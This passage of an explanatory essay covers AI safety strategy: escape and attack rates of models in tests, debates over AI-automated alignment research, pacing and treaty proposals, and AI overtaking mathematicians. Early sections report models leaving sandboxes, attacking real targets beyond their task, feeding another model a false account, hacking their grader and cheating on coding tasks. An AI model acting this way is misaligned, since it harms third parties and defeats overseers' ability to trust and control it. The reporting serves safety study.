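| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models that came after Mythos 5 behaved much better and tried to leave the sandbox much less often. But in the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so much of the apparent progress comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, which behaved exceptionally badly. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the exact rates, because its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour.

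In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, the still newer Opus 5.5 did not attack. They think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two of the company's earlier models.

A bad result in a simulation might overstate the danger, and a good result might only mean that the model had noticed the test. Every time a model acted harmfully in Anthropic's security exercise, its reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes that nothing is real. That seems wise, since Mythos 5's reasoning also described the situation as fake when it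 attacked real targets.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to one of its own decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks with no legitimate solution, where it earned a reward only for giving up. The version without this training did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version with more of the omitted training later averaged about 2.8.

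This is encouraging for the plan because it suggests that developers can reduce a fault in the next generation once they know about it. However, they discovered this fault only after it had affected real systems. The case also shows how an error could enter the chain without any deception by the AI, when a test is too imprecise to outweigh a commercial advantage.

In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight, so the cases are better evidence about recklessness than about deliberate sabotage. A reckless research agent could still do serious damage, for instance by explaining away a failed safety test to finish the project.

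### Who could check the research?

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI could help with some alignment work, such as tracing what happens inside a model. But they think an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than the greatest human geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. Clymer replies that thousands of agents able to do one-year projects might be enough if they worked together. He also asks why an AI that had learned to follow instructions on one-year projects would disobey on similar ones.

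A commenter on his essay replies that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. The incidents of 2026 support the commenter, at least about current models. Automatic checks can often catch cheating on programming tasks, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to an AI would make it more obedient or only better at avoiding oversight. Another commenter recalls an experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the people scoring it could not tell the difference. People might be fooled in the same way by arguments that a new model is safe.

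One reader of *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* thinks the time spent checking AI's research could cancel out much of the benefit of using it. People can reward AI only for research that looks good to them, so they train it to produce work that is hard to distinguish from good research. Skilled people then have to spend a lot of time looking for hidden mistakes. The reader doubts that research would become more than three times as fast. For example, if checking a project took people a third as long as doing it themselves, research could be at most three times as fast, no matter how quickly the AI worked.

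Clymer answers that people would not have to do most of the checking. He imagines superintelligences building Dyson spheres, enormous structures that capture the energy of a star. No human could check their work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could. People could trust its judgement if it was aligned, which would depend on the system that had trained it, and so on back to the first AI. More capable systems produce more work to check, but they can also do more checking.

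This is a reasonable answer to the worry that people will be overwhelmed, but it makes the first AI even more important. It also assumes that the checkers notice the other systems' mistakes. Models with similar training may have the same blind spots, and Opus 4.8 accepted Mythos 5's false account of its situation.

People can still follow the research. Wen and colleagues needed much less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to think of them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. The agents might then produce what Anthropic calls "alien science", which people could use but not verify. Wen and colleagues suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

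More labour might also be the wrong remedy. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* compares alignment to digging through sand that may have bedrock underneath. Thousands of competent agents could clear away the sand, for instance by explaining many small parts of a model, but the remaining questions might require ideas that neither they nor any human could come up with. Nobody knows whether alignment involves such questions, and if it does, developers could make apparent progress for years before reaching them.

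### Whether there would be enough time

The plan requires a period in which AI is good enough to help but not yet able to take over. Even in the slow takeoff that MacAskill expects, that period might last only months to years. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* also predicts that AI will speed up work on capabilities long before it can help much with alignment, because a faster chip is easier to specify and check than a trustworthy model. AI's uneven progress so far supports this prediction. One commenter concludes instead that people should start automating alignment research as soon as possible.

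Clymer thinks one year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human research. If that were still too little, AI might help people arrange a short pause. Whether such speed is enough depends on how much time passes between generations. Suppose aligning a successor takes two years of research at human speed, and AI makes this ten times as fast. The work would then take about two and a half months. That would be fast enough if generations were six months apart, but if they were two months apart, each model would be ready before anyone knew how to align it.

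Companies could also use the same AI researchers to build more capable models sooner. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* predicts that most will, and warns that the plan may mainly give them a reassuring story to tell. The plan cannot prevent this use of AI labour, because it describes only what that labour could achieve.

If the plan works, people do not need to know how to align a superintelligence before they build human-level AI. But before they hand over alignment research, they still need an AI they can trust with it, and every later generation has to be safe before it builds the next. Clymer therefore makes the task that must come first much smaller but does not remove it. He also thinks the arguments in the book are compatible with any chance of takeover between 10% and 90%, so someone could accept his whole case and still consider the risk far too high.

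### Which problems can wait for an aligned superintelligence

If the chain succeeded, people could ask an aligned superintelligence for help with almost every other problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against putting those problems off until then. They think that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to make one important, hard-to-reverse decision after another. If everything happened ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

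MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some of these decisions to later, wiser AI, but not all of them. Some problems will arrive before a superintelligence can help. Others will still exist by then, but the best opportunity to deal with them will have passed.

New weapons are among the problems that may arrive early. An AI far short of superintelligence could help someone make a biological weapon, so defences have to be in place beforehand.

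The question of who controls AI has to be settled early. An aligned superintelligence controlled by a small group, like the committee in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, would not necessarily help anyone else limit that group's power. Companies and countries may also find it easier to agree on fair rules while none of them knows who will be ahead.

Scientific problems can more often wait. If people postpone research on ageing or fusion power until they have better AI, lives and money are lost, but the delay does not usually prevent them from solving the problem later. Many difficult philosophical questions can also wait, as long as nobody has to act on the answer in the meantime.

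Two of the challenges MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss can be only partly left to a superintelligence. It might be much better than people at working out whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, but companies could create billions of them before it exists. It could also advise on how to share the resources of space, but by then the first country or company to get there might already have claimed them. In both cases, people could postpone the final decision and agree now on temporary rules that keep the choice open.

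## Proposals to slow or forbid the approach to superintelligence

Aligning each generation of AI in time would be easier if the generations came more slowly. Some people therefore propose pacing, which means slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up. Others want governments to forbid superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

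In the best-known proposal for pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors, and he fears that its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

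Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability.

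His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that others could verify its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and began working with outside evaluators in the autumn.

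In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states would be much weaker if everyone stopped. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause provided that several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

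### The proposed speed limit

The second essay, from November, outlines a law based on five principles, most of which Lifland quotes. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would check each company's safety practices. A speed limit would restrict the use of AI to improve AI. The fifth principle is to control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

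The most unusual of these proposals is Amodei's speed limit, which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build one successor after another without any human intervention or understanding, and that no company should let it. He accepts routine uses of AI in AI research, such as filtering training data.

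Requiring each AI model to wait before it could help build the next would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds a year. Progress could still be very fast if each round brought a large gain, but the rounds could not keep getting shorter, and Ord found that continually shortening rounds are the main requirement for a singularity.

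Anthropic has taken two voluntary steps to slow its AI development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland notes that Anthropic describes this wait as an experiment. It is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require, and would still allow 26 rounds of improvement a year.

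### How much time these steps would buy

The AI Futures Project replied to the November essay a day later. Lifland calls it a step in the right direction, but the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's modelling. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Suppose the postponed model would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days would set Anthropic back about two and a half days, and the company could then train the model using everything its researchers had learned in the meantime. The group's simulation is much more complicated, but the example shows how a long delay to one training run can cause a short delay overall.

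A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. These are the group's median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All the estimates are very uncertain and depend on the same kind of judgement as the group's forecasts. Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but would make it longer. He also favours limiting the computing power companies can use for AI research. Amodei has more faith in blocking models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety.

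They disagree most about how much time alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States therefore needs an agreement with China. The American lead was about seven months in August, which is shorter than even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The United States therefore could not take that extra time and stay ahead unless China slowed down too. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips partly for this reason.

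Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, the deal the AI Futures Project prefers, and Lifland also names a draft treaty from MIRI as an option. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would restart development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down by other means.

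### A treaty against superintelligence

In October 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably and strong public support for building it. Developers would have to convince the doubters, so disagreements like the one between Yudkowsky and Barak would keep the ban in place.

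In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) draft a treaty between the United States and China that other countries would join later. It would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with up to 10²² operations would need no approval, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be forbidden. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model.

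These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum, and by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty makes exceptions for narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by controlling chips, which are much easier to find than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them with machines that only ASML produces, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their chips to a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about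 four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

Limits on chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, a single chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could be used to check compliance, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

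A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous decision, and members could demand inspections at short notice. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. If someone tried to build it anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved.

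The draft does not specify exactly when the restrictions would end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems, experts agree on methods that would work for a superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to build it. This might take decades. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt anyone could be confident it was long enough. They would not rely on AI to speed up alignment research, because the first systems able to help might be neither aligned nor controllable.

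They also admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers. They answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control the first superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and developers can align it. If superintelligence isn't close, the treaty would create a powerful surveillance system to prevent something that was not about to happen.

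No government is ready to sign the treaty, so MIRI proposes reaching it in stages, starting with secure communication between officials and promises not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The United States and China have made a small start. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Waiting for political support could make the treaty less effective. The treaty mainly controls training, on the assumption that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which is much more intrusive. They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. Since then, AI has helped roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, so controls on training alone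 may no longer be enough.

### Would rivals slow down too?

A slowdown does little good if the people most likely to cause a disaster ignore it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes several other ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to secret programmes or less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military, where it would be less open and perhaps less careful. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating. Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a pause by the leading developer alone, because it requires no enforcement and ends when a competitor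 catches up. Anthropic's delay is close to this kind of pause, but the leading American companies are at most a few months apart, so such a pause could last only that long.

There is some evidence that competitors might cooperate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, although one critic had told Scientific American in June that Musk "would never slow down". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. He did not promise any particular delay, so his reply is better evidence that OpenAI would accept common rules than that it would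 slow down first.

Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its motives may be sincere, but a leading company can also benefit if everyone slows down. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors apparently did not expect the steps to cost the company much. This fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that the steps would hardly slow Anthropic down.

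Anthropic's strategy has another weakness. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its safety practices. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the safety benefits don't justify the speedup, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence.

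These are good reasons to prefer a law to voluntary promises, and Amodei asks for one. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that American states should be free to go further than the federal government in most areas, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### What a year's delay would cost

The strongest moral argument against a long delay is that people would die while they waited. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

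His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. With a chance *x* that it kills everyone immediately, launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%, though Bostrom does not recommend accepting a risk that high. The threshold is so high because, in the model, 1,400 years is worth exactly 35 times as much as 40, and there is no option to wait for AI to become safer.

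The cost of waiting is easier to see over a single year. Suppose AI would end some 60 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. If it also lowers the chance of extinction by *x*, it saves *x* × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

*x* = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9%. Anthropic's postponed training run might add a delay of two or three days, which would have to cut the risk by about 0.004 to 0.006 points. A 30-year halt would have to cut it by about 22 points.

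Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that a halt might have to last for decades. By this calculation, a 10% risk would not justify a halt of 30 years even if the halt removed the risk completely. But the result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived | Delay costs fewer lives, so a smaller cut in risk justifies it |
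| AI launched now would succeed | Some of the people who die during the delay would have died anyway; at a 20% risk, the break-even point falls to about 0.6 points |
| Failure would kill everyone | If many people would survive, only a larger cut justifies the delay |
| All deaths are equally bad | Extinction looks worse if the deaths of young people count for more |
| Other dangers stay the same during the delay | If they grow, only a larger cut justifies the delay |
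| Only people alive now count | If future people count too, a much smaller cut is enough |

The assumption that AI would immediately end all these deaths is especially generous. Doctors would still have to test new treatments and bring them to billions of people. Some treatments could also arrive during a delay, because Amodei would slow development without stopping it and the draft treaty allows specialised medical AI.

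### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom also works out the best length for a delay. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction if AI is launched today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the longest average life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

A negative answer means that waiting costs more than it saves. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The formula then gives these delays:

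| Risk of extinction today | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research progresses quickly, a short delay is enough. If it progresses slowly, waiting achieves little unless the danger is very high. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but not quickly.

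Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a delay. He chose it because it gives an average of 40 remaining years, but only about 0.7% of people die each year (60 million of 8.2 billion), since most are still far from old age. At that rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of nearly 12 years instead of 8 months. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age, but the case for a short delay still depends partly on this simplified death rate.

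Other changes to the model have smaller effects. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. It is shorter if superintelligence would also make life much better. The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch than someone who is young and comfortable, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

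The statistician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### When a pause would help most

Researchers who stop building stronger AI also stop learning from it, so Bostrom distinguishes a delay before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, but once they have it, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in most of his scenarios the best pause comes after AGI is built and before its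 wide release, and lasts from a few months to a few years.

An early pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers trained no new models, AI might improve suddenly when the pause ended, without giving society a chance to get used to weaker versions. To prevent this, the draft treaty would restrict chips and research as well as training.

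Scher and colleagues would stop developing AI before AGI can automate AI research, because once a dangerous model exists, someone could steal it or run it in secret. Bostrom's plan works only if developers can safely study an AI that might be able to take over, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny is possible. Bostrom's plan also depends on every leading developer stopping voluntarily when the potential profits are greatest.

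Amodei's position is between these two. He thinks today's models can already teach researchers a great deal. If he is right, slowing down now would give researchers some of the benefits that Bostrom expects from AGI, without anyone first building something that could take over. Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether today's models can teach researchers enough.

### Counting future generations

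In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. He had planned to work out which timing would minimise the risk of extinction, but has left this for future work, according to a note at the start of the online version. That analysis could completely change the answer, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, whereas a year's delay would not.

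The break-even calculation shows how large the difference could be. If future people count as much as present ones, the 60 million deaths stay the same but the number of lives at stake becomes much larger:

| Who counts | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| The 8.2 billion people alive now | 0.7 percentage points |
| They and 100 billion future people | 0.06 points |
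| They and a trillion future people | 0.006 points |

If 100 billion future people are counted, a 30-year halt would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only two percentage points, so a 10% risk could easily justify it. Someone who thinks that people who may never exist have no claim on those alive now would reject this calculation. Bostrom and MIRI could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how long to wait.

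Counting future people doesn't justify delaying superintelligence forever, because other things could also cause extinction. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay gives people more time for alignment research but also prolongs their exposure to dangers such as engineered diseases, which a safe superintelligence could reduce. Suppose these other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points, however many future people there might be. Delay would stop being worthwhile once safety research could no longer reduce the risk that quickly.

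A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom thinks this is a particular danger of a strictly enforced global agreement, because nobody would be left to continue the work elsewhere. If superintelligence would greatly improve life for thousands of years, future generations would benefit from people eventually building it as well as from their waiting until it was safe.

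## Mathematics in 2026: people overtaken but unharmed

The main reason for slowing AI down is to prevent a catastrophe, but people can also lose their central place without one. This has partly happened in mathematics. Within a few months in 2026, AI became better than any human at solving open problems. No disaster followed, though many mathematicians feel they have lost something important.

### How AI took the lead

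In the summer, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in fields from group theory to cryptography (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). There had been no progress on the main question of any of them for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *1st August 2026* that an early version of GPT-6 Astra found each solution for less than $2,000, but that OpenAI did not say how often it spent that much and failed.

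The result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations came in September. It reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and 42% of the results had a complete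 proof checked by computer in Lean.

Most of these results took little effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that they came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

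One result, which took much more computing, was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that there are none right of 7/8 or left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. For primes up to 10⁸⁰, this limits the error in the standard estimate of their number to roughly 10⁷⁰, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10⁴⁰. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic completed the proof of the full hypothesis with Claude's help six weeks later, on 20 November.

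A company's list of successes is a poor measure of a whole field because the company chose which problems to try. To avoid this selection bias, the blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, averaging less than one a year, and the previous record for a single year was four.

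The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only a rough guide to its importance. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it does not show what AI can do alone. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share for AI in the October release, 78 of 372. These figures address the common doubt that AI might mostly find counterexamples.

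Both counts cover only questions that people had already asked. They provide no evidence about whether AI can find good new ones.

### What mathematicians say they have lost

Many mathematicians miss the experience of discovery. Dave Anderson's *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) describes the hours of working through examples and failed proofs that are necessary for "the feeling of illumination when the pieces all fall into place". Now anyone can paste an open problem into an AI and wait an hour or two. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, calls the use of AI "doping". She writes of her career in research, "I was part of this collective adventure, which I believed would never end." But she blames mathematicians for caring too much about prizes and publications before AI arrived.

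Some researchers lost a specific goal. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked her whole career towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The October release included a proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), recounts that their nine-year-old son taunted her by saying that a robot had solved her problem. She could at least feel vindicated, since many of her colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true.

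She also found the proof extremely hard to understand and could not read the paper without help from AI. "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics," she told Aaronson. Human proofs can be hard to follow too. Klainerman and other mathematicians needed well over two thousand pages to prove that rotating black holes are stable, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that would show why. But people wrote those pages and could explain them to others. When OpenAI published its proofs, nobody had yet understood most of them.

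Young mathematicians may have the most to lose. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments by mathematicians, Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the craft. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said the release had "annihilated" his field of research. He also warned that it could discourage young scholars.

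The open problems themselves had been useful. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, calls them a resource, built up over decades or centuries, that gives mathematicians long-term goals and a measure of progress. The Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) fears that good problems could become scarce because AI is using them up faster than people can replace them. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding an extremely distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but without drinking water.

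Some of the anger is about how AI companies behave. Wilton objects that OpenAI did not name authors or submit its papers to journals. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests an event at Caltech where people would prompt AI to solve research problems. It accuses AI companies of taking the prestige and leaving mathematicians to check the results without pay. *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens* (Manach, 2026) reports that 25 Fields medallists had already condemned such practices in September. After the October release, more than a thousand mathematicians promised not to work for AI companies or use AI in their research, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*.

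OpenAI could meet many of these objections. It consulted an advisory group of mathematicians before the October release, promised clearer papers and said it would fund workshops to help people understand the results. But even if it behaved perfectly, its model would still be better than people at solving open problems, and Moshkovitz would still have lost her own problem.

### What they have kept

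Other mathematicians welcome at least part of the change. Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's solutions used a favourite trick of his, on problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned, but concluded that mathematicians should radically widen their idea of what they do, because the list of skills they can defend as human is shrinking. Moshkovitz thinks mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI can help check and carry out. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, gave an October video the title *There's never been a better time to go into math*.

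Klainerman agrees with Sanderson because he thinks the main purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. His best example is the equation of degree five. In the nineteenth century, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman expects people to keep choosing the questions and developing ideas like Galois's even if AI one day proves every theorem.

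It is uncertain how long they will keep this role. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. That is a reason to be careful about making the prediction, but doesn't make it less likely to be true. His better argument is that AI has so far succeeded mainly on questions people had already formulated, using concepts people had already developed.

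Mathematicians are no longer the best at solving problems, but their field still needs them to decide which questions are worth asking and to make sense of the answers. People are also still in control, but more of that control now belongs to the staff of a few AI companies, who decide which problems to try and when to publish.

### Why Go and chess players had it easier

People kept playing chess and Go after computers beat the best players. The best players now study with programs that would easily beat them, and tournaments ban such programs during play. But some players lost their motivation. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and named AI as a reason.

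djbinder thinks the experience of Go players is perhaps the closest comparison to that of mathematicians, but sees an important difference. Go is a contest between people, so professionals can go on competing with each other however strong the programs become. Mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. Two Go players can start a new game tomorrow, but nobody can be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis again.

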